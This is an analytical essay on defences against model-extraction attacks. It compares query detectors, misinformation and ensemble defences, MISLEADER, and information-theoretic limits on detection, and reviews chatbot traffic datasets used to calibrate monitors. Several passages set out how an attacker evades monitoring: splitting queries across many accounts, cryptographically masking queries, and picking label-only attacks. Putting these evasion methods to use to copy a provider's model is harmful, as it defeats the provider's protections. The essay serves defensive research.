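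The Caltech failure was measured, but Atli and colleagues also argue, without testing it, that an attacker with plenty of in-distribution data would reduce any such detector to chance, which they put at 50%. That figure fits a detector retrained to separate two sets of images from the same source. For a detector that is already running, the last column of the table gives a better estimate. An attacker with photographs from the bird archive would have about 7% of her queries flagged, and one with suitable retina scans about 1%. Detectors that flag the fewest queries from honest clients would also flag the fewest of hers, and this problem isn't specific to this design.

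Whether an attacker can get realistic data is less certain. Atli and colleagues point to public datasets, search engines and data vendors, and conclude that it is unrealistic to assume the attacker can't. This is easy to accept for bird pictures and harder for retina scans. They also didn't test data that is only partly realistic, such as bird pictures from holiday albums, so it is unclear how well the detector would handle it.

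### Wrong answers for unusual queries

An attacker whose queries are blocked knows it and can change her approach. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) proposed giving her wrong answers instead.

The provider trains the target on its usual data and also on a set of unrelated images, for which it learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes. This is called *outlier exposure*, and it makes low confidence a better sign of an out-of-distribution query. The provider then trains a second model, $\hat f$, to give the correct class as little probability as possible. For each query, the service takes the target's highest class probability $y_{\max}$, compares it with a threshold $\tau$, and blends the two models' answers:

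$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu (y_{\max}-\tau)}}.$$

With $\nu = 1000$, the value used in the experiments, this is practically a switch. A query 0.01 above the threshold gets an answer that is more than 99.99% genuine, and one 0.01 below it gets an answer that is almost entirely false.

Kariyappa and Qureshi justify the design by saying that all existing attacks send out-of-distribution queries. It works very well against such attacks. When they attacked a classifier of 17 kinds of flower with 50,000 queries from ImageNet, the copy reached only 14.3% accuracy. With Prediction Poisoning, an older defence that distorts the answers to all queries, the copy reached 63.6%. Both defences considerably reduced the service's accuracy for honest clients, from 98.2% to about 91%. When Kariyappa and Qureshi limited this loss to half a percentage point,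 the copies still lost up to 40% in accuracy.

They didn't test an attacker with in-distribution images, arguing that anyone with a labelled dataset from $P$ can train her own model. That is true, but an attacker who needs the service has images without labels. If the service correctly classifies 98% of honest users' flower photographs, it will also correctly label about 98% of hers, provided they come from the same source. Shafran and colleagues' altered target has the same limitation.

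The defence also assumes that honest clients send in-distribution queries. A birdwatcher who submits a blurred picture taken through a window could get the wrong species. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest matching the confidence of the false answers to that of the real ones so that an attacker can't tell them apart, but then honest clients couldn't tell them apart either.

*Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) removes the switch. The provider trains several models together to agree on the training data and disagree as much as possible on a set of unrelated images. A secret function based on an image classifier's output selects which model answers each query, so small changes to an image rarely change the selection. In-distribution queries get much the same answer from every model. The answers to out-of-distribution queries change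 inconsistently from one image to the next, so a substitute model trained on them learns very little.

These results come closest in this group to directly testing what happens as the attacker's data improve. The surrogate attack sends images from another dataset, while the seed-and-perturb attack starts from a small number of in-distribution images. All the copies were trained on full probabilities.

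| Target's task | Attacker's queries | Copy, no defence | Copy, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Pictures of clothing | 90.2% | 51.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Perturbed digits | 88.5% | 79.0% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 34.8% | 15.3% |
| Clothing | Perturbed clothing | 73.3% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.4% | 68.5% |

The ensemble lowered the accuracy of every copy trained on surrogate data by 17 to 39 points, but lowered that of the copy trained on perturbed clothing images by only one point. A variant of the perturbed-image attack did slightly better against the ensemble than against the undefended model. This is probably because the perturbed images stay close to $P$, where the ensemble's members have learned to give the same predictions. On digits, the defence still lowered the perturbed-image copy's accuracy by nine points, so an attacker with a few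 in-distribution seeds doesn't always defeat it. Kariyappa and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 with perturbed images, but that copy reached only 22% accuracy with or without the defence.

### Do better detectors solve the problem?

Both of these defences need a set of unrelated images for training, and they may not work if the attacker's images are unlike that set. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAME*, avoid this by training only on the provider's own data. An autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of the training images. Since it has only seen those images, it should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. The provider also trains an auxiliary copy of the target, $F_{\text{aux}}$, on the reconstructions. For a query $x$ with reconstruction $\hat x$ and target $F$, the score is

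$$s(x) = \alpha\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert F(x)-F_{\text{aux}}(\hat x)\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of each part. The second part is there for perturbed images, which the autoencoder reconstructs about as well as real ones.

Xie and colleagues compared SAME with outlier exposure and a detector based on disagreement within a diverse ensemble. The figures below are the shares of honest images each method flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of attack queries.

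| Target and attack queries | Outlier exposure | Ensemble disagreement | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits from another collection | 43.6% | 64.2% | 1.3% |
| MNIST, perturbed digits | 84.6% | 79.6% | 27.4% |
| CIFAR-10, images from CIFAR-100 | 60.8% | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, perturbed images | 64.4% | 71.4% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10, generated images | 44.3% | 49.7% | 12.5% |

This is a harsh result for the older methods, although it comes from the developers of a rival and the ensemble was never meant to be a detector. For perturbed digits, outlier exposure was close to guessing. SAME is clearly better, but on CIFAR-10 it would still turn away about half the honest images to catch nearly all of an attack that uses perturbed or related ones. (Xie and colleagues' text and table also disagree about CIFAR-10, with an overall detection score of 92.5% in one and 84.0% in the other for the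 CIFAR-100 attack.)

In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with 1% malicious queries, SAME flagged 61% of honest images when set to catch 95% of the malicious ones. About one flagged query in 65 would come from an attacker.

In the first row of the table, SAME easily detected the attacker's images even though they were handwritten digits too, but it might also flag real clients. The honest images in this test all came from MNIST itself, whereas a real client's digits would come from another source, as the attacker's did. PRADA's evaluation was a harder test of false alarms, because some of its honest clients sent postal digits.

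### MISLEADER and its simulated attacker

*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same criticism of earlier defences. Modern models learn from large, varied public datasets, so attackers can collect similar data, which makes detecting out-of-distribution queries unreliable. The defence replaces the target $f_t$ with a new model $d$ that gives useful answers but is supposed to be hard to copy. It doesn't try to tell attackers from honest clients.

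They write this as a problem with two levels. Let $U(f, g; D)$ be the agreement between models $f$ and $g$ on inputs from distribution $D$, scaled from 0 to 1. At the lower level, the attacker trains the substitute $f_s$ that best imitates $d$ on her own queries, which come from $Q$. At the upper level, the provider anticipates this and chooses $d$ to maximise

$$U(f_t, d; P) - \lambda\, U(f_s, f_t; Q).$$

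The first term rewards $d$ for agreeing with the original model on the provider's data. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises $d$ if the attacker's substitute resembles the original.

The provider doesn't know $Q$, so Cheng and colleagues replace it with copies of the training images altered at random by cropping, flipping, tilting, recolouring or turning them grey. Training then alternates between teaching a simulated attacker to imitate $d$ on the altered images and changing $d$ so that it stays close to the original on the unaltered images but becomes harder to imitate on the altered ones. The provider does this for three different network architectures and averages their probabilities, because a substitute copies best when its architecture matches the model behind the service.

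| Attack | Copy, no defence | Copy, MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, generated images, probabilities | 87.4% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, generated images, labels only | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Knockoff nets | 85.4% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-100, generated images, probabilities | 58.7% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-100, generated images, labels only | 72.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, Knockoff nets | 53.0% | 28.8% |

MISLEADER beat nearly all the defences in the comparison without reducing accuracy for honest clients. The defended model scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 94.9% for the original, presumably because it averages three models.

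The results look weaker if the attacker can choose her method. Someone who receives probabilities can ignore them and run the label-only attack. Against the defended CIFAR-10 model, this would give her a copy with 71% accuracy instead of 41%, using 8 million queries instead of 20 million. On CIFAR-100 she would get 56% instead of 15%, with a twentieth of the queries. Prediction Poisoning has the same weakness in Cheng and colleagues' tests, where the label-only copy of CIFAR-10 reached 84.1%, almost as high as with no defence. A provider that returns probabilities should therefore judge these defences by the label-only rows. The label-only attack does assume slightly more about the attacker's data, because its image generator was trained on real pictures of unrelated classes.

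The experiments also don't include the attacker who motivated the work. Cheng and colleagues describe the Knockoff nets queries as similar to the training data but don't name the datasets. Their results for the undefended model and the diverse ensemble, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, match those in the 2021 ensemble paper to the second decimal place. In that paper, the attacker copied the digit classifier using pictures of clothing. If the new experiments used the same images, the digit result (a drop from 90.2% to 40.4%) was measured on the out-of-distribution queries that the defence was meant to stop relying on.

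An attacker with in-distribution photographs would probably do about as well against MISLEADER as against an undefended model. MISLEADER trains $d$ to agree with the original on $P$, and on CIFAR-10 $d$ is slightly more accurate than the original, so her labels would be slightly better than without the defence. The objective's two goals conflict if $Q$ equals $P$, because a substitute that imitates $d$ well on $Q$ also imitates the original. The provider can prevent that only by making $d$ worse for honest clients. Cheng and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.1, so accuracy for honest clients would usually take priority.

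Their two theorems don't rule this out. One covers the case $Q = P$, but it bounds how far the objective measured on a finite sample can differ from its true value, and the true value could still be good for the attacker. The other, for an attacker with generated images, puts an upper limit on the difference between her substitute's error on those images and on real ones. A theorem that guaranteed protection would have to put a lower limit on the substitute's error.

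The altered training images are therefore a data assumption too, though a looser one than in the earlier defences. MISLEADER needs the attacker's queries to be far enough from $P$ that $d$ can treat them differently, and close enough to the altered images that $d$'s training on those images carries over. The second condition seems fairly easy to meet, because the defence also reduced the accuracy of copies trained on generated images, which needn't look like cropped or recoloured photographs. It is hard to say how much of this reduction comes from the altered images and how much from averaging three architectures, because Cheng and colleagues varied the architectures but didn't try other substitutes for $Q$.

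The choice of altered images might also affect honest clients. Phone pictures are often badly cropped, tilted or oddly coloured, and MISLEADER trains $d$ to be hard to imitate on such images. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy only on the standard test sets. A provider could check for this effect with little effort by altering some labelled test images in the same way and comparing the defended and original models' accuracy on them.

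## Can any detector catch an attacker who queries like an honest client?

SAME caught attacks that older detectors missed, but even the best possible detector would miss some attackers, because their queries don't contain enough evidence. A short calculation gives this limit, which depends on how far the attacker query distribution $Q$ differs from the honest query distribution $B$.

### The limit for a single query

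Suppose that honest clients of the bird classifier and an attacker send three kinds of picture in these proportions:

| Picture | Honest clients | Attacker | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden birds | 80% | 50% | −30 |
| Rare birds | 10% | 45% | +35 |
| Anything else | 10% | 5% | −5 |

Suppose a detector uses only the kind of picture to decide which queries to flag. If it flags rare birds, it flags 45% of the attacker's queries and 10% of the honest ones. This gap of 35 points is the largest that any choice of kinds can give. For example, flagging "anything else" as well would raise the rates to 50% and 20%, a gap of 30 points.

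The largest possible gap is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions:

$$d(Q,B) = \max_A\,[Q(A)-B(A)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |Q(x)-B(x)|.$$

Here $A$ is any set of inputs and $Q(A)$ is the probability that an attack query falls in it. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. However complicated a detector is, it ends up flagging some set $A$ of inputs. Its true positive rate is then $Q(A)$ and its false positive rate is $B(A)$, so

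$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le d(Q,B).$$

Randomizing the detector doesn't help, because choosing randomly among several sets only averages their gaps. The limit applies even if the designer knows $Q$ and $B$ exactly, which no provider does.

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies the same bound to software that looks for AI-written essays, where the university wants a false positive rate below 1% for every student, not just on average. The bound then depends on the distance between the AI's text and the most similar student's. If that distance is 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays. A provider that wants a low false positive rate for every honest client has the same problem. An attacker who sends the bird classifier sharp photographs of every species may look nothing like its average user, but a lot like a museum cataloguing its collection.

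Detection results also give a lower bound on the distance between attack queries and honest ones. Atli and colleagues' detector beat random flagging by 19 percentage points on the Caltech task, so the distance there was at least 0.19 and possibly much larger. On perturbed digits, outlier exposure had a gap of only 10 points, while SAME had a gap of 68 on the same attack. A poor detection result therefore doesn't prove that the attacker has reached the limit.

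### Many queries from one account

A provider that sees an account's whole history has more evidence. Suppose an account sends $n$ queries, each drawn independently from $B$ if the client is honest and from $Q$ if she is an attacker. Start with $n$ honest queries and replace them with attack queries one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of an alarm by at most $d$, so after $n$ replacements

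$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \min(1,\; n\,d).$$

The detection and false alarm rates are now measured per account. With $d = 0.001$ and 50 queries per account, $nd$ is 0.05, so the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most 0.05. A provider that accepts false alarms on 1% of honest accounts can therefore catch at most 6% of attackers who send 50 queries. At 100,000 queries, $nd$ is 100, so the bound no longer limits detection.

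The provider may still not catch the attacker. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) shows that the distance between two sets of $n$ queries can grow much more slowly than $nd$, where $d$ is the distance for a single query. Two attackers, both with $d = 0.001$ from honest clients, show how much this growth can vary.

One attacker sends pictures like those of honest clients, except that one in a thousand is of a kind no honest client ever sends, so the provider only has to look for that kind. A second attacker sends only the kinds of pictures that honest clients send, but 50.05% of hers show a bird in flight, compared with 49.95% of theirs. After 100,000 queries, she has sent about 100 more pictures of flying birds than an honest client would have, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 158 in either direction.

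| Queries in the account | Upper limit | Best gap, rare giveaway | Best gap, slight excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

In the case with the slight excess, the gap can't exceed $\sqrt{n}\,d$, or 0.32 for 100,000 queries. The provider would need about 2.7 million queries for a gap of 0.9. Kontorovich also proves that an ideal detector achieves a gap of at least about $0.18 \times \min(1, \sqrt{n}\,d)$ against either attacker.

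A distance of 0.001 requires very good imitation. If the true distance is 0.19, the smallest value consistent with Atli and colleagues' Caltech result, then $nd$ passes 1 at the sixth query. An ideal detector would have a gap of about 0.8 after 50 queries, even if the attacker's queries contained only a slight excess of one kind of picture and no giveaway. Holiday-album pictures of birds might well be at least that far from what honest clients send.

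The calculation also assumes that queries are independent. PRADA looks for dependence between queries, such as a picture followed by a slightly altered copy. An attacker who wants to stay within the limit has to imitate an honest client's whole query history, including how often the client sends two photos of the same bird.

### Splitting the queries and pooling them again

An attacker who needs 100,000 answers can open 2,000 accounts and send 50 queries from each. With $d = 0.001$, the limit is again 0.05 for each account. A provider with a 1% false positive rate would therefore catch at most about 6% of the accounts, or 120, and the attacker could replace those at little cost.

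If the provider discovers that the accounts belong together, perhaps because they share a payment card, it can examine their 100,000 queries as one history and undo the split. Without such a link, it can still pool everyone's traffic and ask whether the total looks honest. Suppose honest clients send 1.9 million queries over the same period, so that the attacker's share is $\rho = 5\%$. A query picked at random from the pool then comes from the mixture $(1-\rho)B + \rho Q$, whose distance from $B$ is

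$$\rho\,d = 0.05 \times 0.001 = 0.00005.$$

The pool contains $N = 2$ million queries, so $N\rho d$ is 100, the same as when the attacker used one account. The upper limit therefore no longer restricts detection. If she has a giveaway, the pool contains about 100 telltale pictures for the provider to find.

If she has only a slight excess of one kind of picture, pooling recovers much less. Her 100 extra pictures of flying birds must now be distinguished from a chance variation of about 707 in 2 million queries. The best gap falls from 0.25 to 0.06. A longer observation period would help, since the excess grows with $N$ and the chance variation only with $\sqrt{N}$. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports a strong effect of this kind for language-model queries, with detection of traffic that was 5% hostile rising from 1.2% with 100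 pooled queries to 74.4% with 1,500.

Pooling queries across accounts can also expose connections that no single account shows. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) describes a way to find which few features a model uses by comparing the model's answers on a random input and on a slightly changed version of that input. Each input looks random by itself. An attacker could send the original from one account and the changed version from another, and only a provider that compared the accounts would notice the pairs.

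A pooled alarm shows that somebody is probably copying the model, but not who, so the provider still has to identify the attacker or change the service for everyone. The provider also needs to know $B$ very precisely, because the attacker in the example shifts the mix of pictures by only 0.00005. A cold week that brings unusual birds into gardens could easily shift it by more.

### Few attackers among many clients

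In the earlier example of 10,000 clients, ten of them attackers, a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 9 attackers and about 100 honest clients. If $\pi$ is the share of accounts that belong to attackers, the probability that a flagged account is one of them is

$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8\%.$$

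Catching every attacker would raise this only to 9%. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins on a computer network. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that the person on duty would soon ignore them. He doubted that real detectors could reach the lower false alarm rate while still catching most intrusions.

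The base rate and the distance limit together restrict a detector more than either does alone. If the account-level limit is 0.05 and one account in 1,000 is hostile, a provider that wants at least half its alarms to be right must keep its false positive rate to about 0.005%. It would then catch at most 5% of attackers. If there were 10 attackers, it would catch at most one every two times it ran the test, on average.

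But splitting queries across accounts changes this calculation in the provider's favour, because the attacker's accounts are no longer rare. If she opens 2,000 accounts beside 10,000 honest ones, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 6% would flag 100 honest accounts and 120 of hers. She would still keep 94% of her accounts, but more than half the flagged accounts would be hers, so the provider would have good reason to investigate them and look for links among them.

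### Artificial queries that look honest

So far the attacker has needed data close to what honest clients send. With cryptography, an attacker could instead use a $Q$ that is far from $B$ but that no detector can distinguish from $B$ in a reasonable computing time.

The idea relies on a problem called *learning parity with noise* (LPN). Someone holds a secret string of bits, repeatedly picks a random set of positions and reports whether the secret has an odd number of ones there, with occasional errors. Simple algebra would reveal the secret if there were no errors, but cryptographers know of no efficient method that works despite them, and the LPN assumption is that none exists. If the assumption holds, nobody with limited computing power can tell the reports from coin flips.

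Canetti and Karchmer use this to disguise queries. Take a simple model that works on strings of $n$ bits and returns $f(x) = 1$ if the input has an odd number of ones among certain hidden positions, and 0 otherwise. To learn whether position 3 is one of them, an attacker would like to send an input $q$ with a one in position 3 and zeros everywhere else. A monitor would soon notice a series of nearly empty inputs, so she does the following:

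1. She sends $n$ random inputs $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and records the answers.
2. She picks secret random bits $s_1, \dots, s_n$, combines the inputs for which $s_i = 1$, and flips a few bits of the result at random. This gives a mask $m = s_1a_1 \oplus \dots \oplus s_na_n \oplus e$, where $\oplus$ is addition without carrying and $e$ marks the flipped bits.
3. She sends $q \oplus m$. Under the LPN assumption, no efficient monitor can distinguish this from a random input.
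4. She removes the mask's effect from the answer:

$$f(q) = f(q \oplus m) \oplus s_1 f(a_1) \oplus \dots \oplus s_n f(a_n) \oplus f(e).$$

She knows every term on the right except $f(e)$, which is more often 0 than 1 if both $e$ and the hidden positions contain few ones. She can repeat the query with new masks to be more certain.

Masks also work for decision trees, which predict through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Single answers no longer decode correctly, so Canetti and Karchmer combine many answers to find small groups of features whose parity correlates with the model's output, then build the copy from those groups.

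*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) turns this into a general result about "observational" defences, which try to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is *complete* if honest clients can use the model freely, and *sound* if it catches attackers and stops them from copying the model. The paper proves that no efficient observational defence can be both complete and sound for models that polynomial-size decision trees can compute, where a tree's size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input features. The proof assumes that the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem stays hard even for algorithms with much more than polynomial running time. The attack in the proof needs no knowledge of how the defence works and doesn't adapt its queries along the way.

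This rules out a query monitor that provably protects every model, since it would have to protect small decision trees too. It doesn't rule out a monitor that protects a particular image classifier. Karchmer describes how a complete and sound defence could provably prevent extraction if the model is hard to learn from random examples. To escape detection, an attacker would have to query like an honest client, and those queries wouldn't teach her enough to copy the model.

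The disguise also depends on what honest clients send. Canetti and Karchmer's masked queries resemble uniformly random bits, so they pass as honest only where honest queries also look random. Karchmer extends the method to some other distributions in which each feature varies independently of the rest, but only for models that use very few features. Photographs don't fit these distributions because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. A masked photograph would look like static, and even a crude filter would stop it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a practical number of queries, since an attack can be efficient in theory and still need more than any client could send.

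Providers could return false answers to suspicious queries, as adaptive misinformation does. Canetti and Karchmer offer a partial countermeasure for an attacker who already has some random inputs with correct answers. She mixes these inputs with her masked queries. Since an efficient monitor can't tell them apart, it can't reliably falsify only the answers she wants to learn from. She may still fail to copy the model, but she will probably notice the tampering and stop before training on bad answers.

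For services that classify photographs or handle text, the attacker's data are therefore a more immediate concern than cryptographic disguises. The assumption about those data limits how well any detector can perform. A provider that expects to catch 90% of attackers' accounts while flagging 1% of honest ones assumes that the two kinds of account history are at least 0.89 apart. If attackers can get data that bring the histories closer than that, the provider has to link accounts or observe something besides the queries, such as payment details or the timing of requests.

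## How can a provider learn what honest clients send?

A provider needs the honest query distribution $B$ to set a detector's threshold and to know how many honest clients the detector will flag. The provider can only estimate $B$ from a sample of queries, and some of the clients in that sample may be attackers. Researchers usually use the target model's test set instead, but it is drawn from $P$ rather than $B$, so they can underestimate false alarms.

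A published false alarm rate can be badly wrong for another service. In its original tests on images, PRADA raised false alarms for at most 0.6% of honest query sequences. When Liu and colleagues ran it on text, it flagged 51.6% of the honest streams and 49.0% of the attackers'. Much of the increase in false alarms is probably due to the change from images to text, but a provider relying on the published rate would still have had to deal with them.

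### How quickly live traffic changes

The best public evidence on live traffic comes from chatbots. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, took about 1,000 conversations a day from Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They used a language model to sort them into nine categories by what the user wanted. Four of the categories changed like this:

| What the user wanted | First ten days | Last ten days |
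|---|---|---|
| To look up a simple fact | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| To gather information for a task | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| To generate or edit text | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| To reach a website | 5.3% | 1.7% |

The combined share of fact lookups and website requests fell by 16.8 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the two periods was at least 0.168. The distance between the careful attackers in the earlier examples and honest clients was only 0.001. A detector that compared September's queries with April's would find a much larger change than those attackers cause, even if every client were honest.

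Most of this change came from new users, who used Copilot differently from earlier ones. Individual users kept their habits, so an established client's history is a fairly steady guide to what that client will send next. But a new account has no history, and many of an attacker's accounts will be new.

Hicke and Tomlinson also found that the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Programming made up 5.1% of conversations for people active on at most ten days and 8.9% for those active on 26 days or more. An attacker who needs thousands of answers will look most like a heavy user, so the provider should measure false alarms for heavy users separately.

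### Where a provider can find honest queries

The provider's own logs are the only direct sample of its $B$, but they don't include queries from future customers. They may also miss queries sent through other companies that sell access to its models. For example, Anthropic's study of its own programming interface (API) doesn't cover use of its models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud Vertex, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. If the provider already blocks unusual queries, its logs will contain too few queries from the honest clients it has driven away.

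Before launch, a provider has no logs, so it has to run a trial. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran something similar for *WildChat*. They offered free access to two chatbots, with no account needed, in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. In just over a year, they collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses.

A company that tests a paid service by offering a free, anonymous one would learn little about what paying customers send, because such a service attracts particular kinds of people. Zhao and colleagues hosted their chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for machine learning developers, and people shared the link on Reddit forums. They therefore expected the IT community and users of those forums to be overrepresented. They also suspected that anonymity attracted people with requests they wouldn't make under their own names. In their data,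 10.5% of user messages were marked as toxic by at least one of two automatic filters.

Other providers can use WildChat as a ready-made sample, but it may not resemble their own traffic. Even among light users, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations, compared with 3.5% on Copilot, and programming made up 14.5%, compared with 5.1%. Across all 30 topics in Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison, the distance between the two groups of light users is about 0.32. Spanish accounts for under 3% of WildChat messages, so the dataset offers little relevant data to a provider whose customers mostly speak Spanish.

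The later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and has many automated clients. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of its conversations share their first 500 characters with at least 100 others. Some of these templates ask for training data. One, with 44,020 conversations, requests synthetic examples of different styles of thinking, and another, with 21,045, requests questions with step-by-step answers in Vietnamese. Together they make up about 2% of the collection. Nobody knows what the senders did with the answers, but collecting data for a substitute model would look the same. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), the non-toxic version of the release leaves out the conversations that the filters flagged. A detector calibrated on that version might treat people who send flagged messages as attackers.

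*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides another million conversations, with 25 models, from a demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these as evaluation sessions, in which people probe the models and often start with adversarial or explicit prompts. English makes up 78% of the messages, compared with 53% in WildChat. *WildVis* (2024) maps both collections and shows that their topics differ too, with a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and one of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M is also of little use for measuring false alarms per client, because it has too little information about users to follow individual clients, as *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) points out.

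Large providers have much better samples but publish only summaries. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, software sorted the study's 1.5 million conversations and the researchers read none of them. The United Nations University notes that the study excludes, among others, business and education customers, under-18s and anyone not logged in. OpenAI has since published figures up to September 2026, but these also cover only individual accounts, and it reports organisations separately.

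The categories in these studies are broad. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, notes that "seeking information" covers both medical symptoms and celebrity trivia. The studies can also miss rare uses. Anthropic's tool for these studies, described in *Clio* (2024), groups similar conversations and summarises each group. To protect privacy, it drops small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 chats, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026). If a profession accounts for one conversation in 100,000, a sample of a million would contain about ten of its conversations, too few to appear in the published summary.

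Some of Anthropic's studies do cover automated clients. Its September 2025 report found more coding and office work among API customers, who query the model through their own programs, than among users of its chat website. Each group's queries also change over time. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding was moving from the website to the API, and that the ten most common tasks on the website had fallen from 24% of traffic in November to 19% in February. A provider that serves both groups needs a separate estimate of $B$ for each.

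Summaries can show a provider which uses are missing from its own sample, but the provider can't use them to calibrate a detector that works on the text of the queries, such as the one Liu and colleagues propose.

### Comparing a window of traffic with the past

Liu and colleagues' detector needs examples of past honest queries but none of attacks. It works on a window of 1,500 queries, which may come from one account or many:

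1. A small public language model turns each query into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The detector draws 1,500 past honest queries at random and measures how far the window differs from them.
3. It repeats this with 20 such draws and averages the results.
4. It flags the window if the average exceeds a threshold.

The measure in the second step is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). For past queries $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and window queries $t_1, \dots, t_m$, its square is estimated by

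$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(r_i, r_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(t_i, t_j) - \frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(r_i, t_j).$$

The function $k$ gives the similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first term is the average similarity among the past queries, the second is the average within the window, and the third is twice the average between the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are instead 0.30 among past queries, 0.34 within the window and 0.28 between the two sets, the result is $0.30 + 0.34 - 0.56 = 0.08$.

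Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of honest batches and set the threshold at the value that 95% of the results fell below. They tested the detector on 14 combinations of honest and attack queries. The table compares it with PRADA and Mahalanobis distance, two older methods that they adapted to the same windows. Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries lie from the centre of past honest traffic.

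| Attacker's share of the window | MMD | Mahalanobis | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The false alarm rate was 0.3%, rather than the 5% a threshold set at 95% would normally produce, because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. With only one comparison per window, the rate was 5.3%.

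The drop in detection at a 5% share follows from the formula. If a share $\rho$ of the window comes from the attacker, the expected value of $\text{MMD}^2$ is $\rho^2$ times its value for pure attack traffic. This factor is 1/100 at a 10% share and 1/400 at 5%. Random variation is roughly inversely proportional to the window size, so if the attacker halves her share, the provider needs a window about four times as large to detect her equally well.

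### How far the results apply to real clients

Only one of the 14 combinations used queries from real clients, namely the medical questions in WildChat. The honest queries in the others came from datasets built to train or test language models, such as film reviews and news articles. In 12 combinations, the attacker's queries came from Wikipedia text. The detector could therefore often succeed by noticing a difference in topic or style, as the separate results suggest:

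| Honest queries | Attack queries | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Selected Wikipedia text | 100% | 100% |
| Reading questions (SQuAD) | SQuAD prompts in a fixed template | 100% | 100% |
| Medical questions from WildChat | Generated medical questions | 46.7% | 100% |
| Reading questions (SQuAD) | Wikipedia text | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | Wikipedia text | 4.0% | 51.3% |

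SQuAD and BoolQ are both based on Wikipedia articles, so the attacker's text in the last two rows was close to the honest queries. In those rows, the detector missed nearly all windows with a 5% share. The medical result is the most realistic, but it varied widely among the three runs.

In the second row, the detector probably responded to the template. Honest automated clients use templates too, so a shop that sends 20,000 product descriptions to be translated with the same instruction might look just as suspicious.

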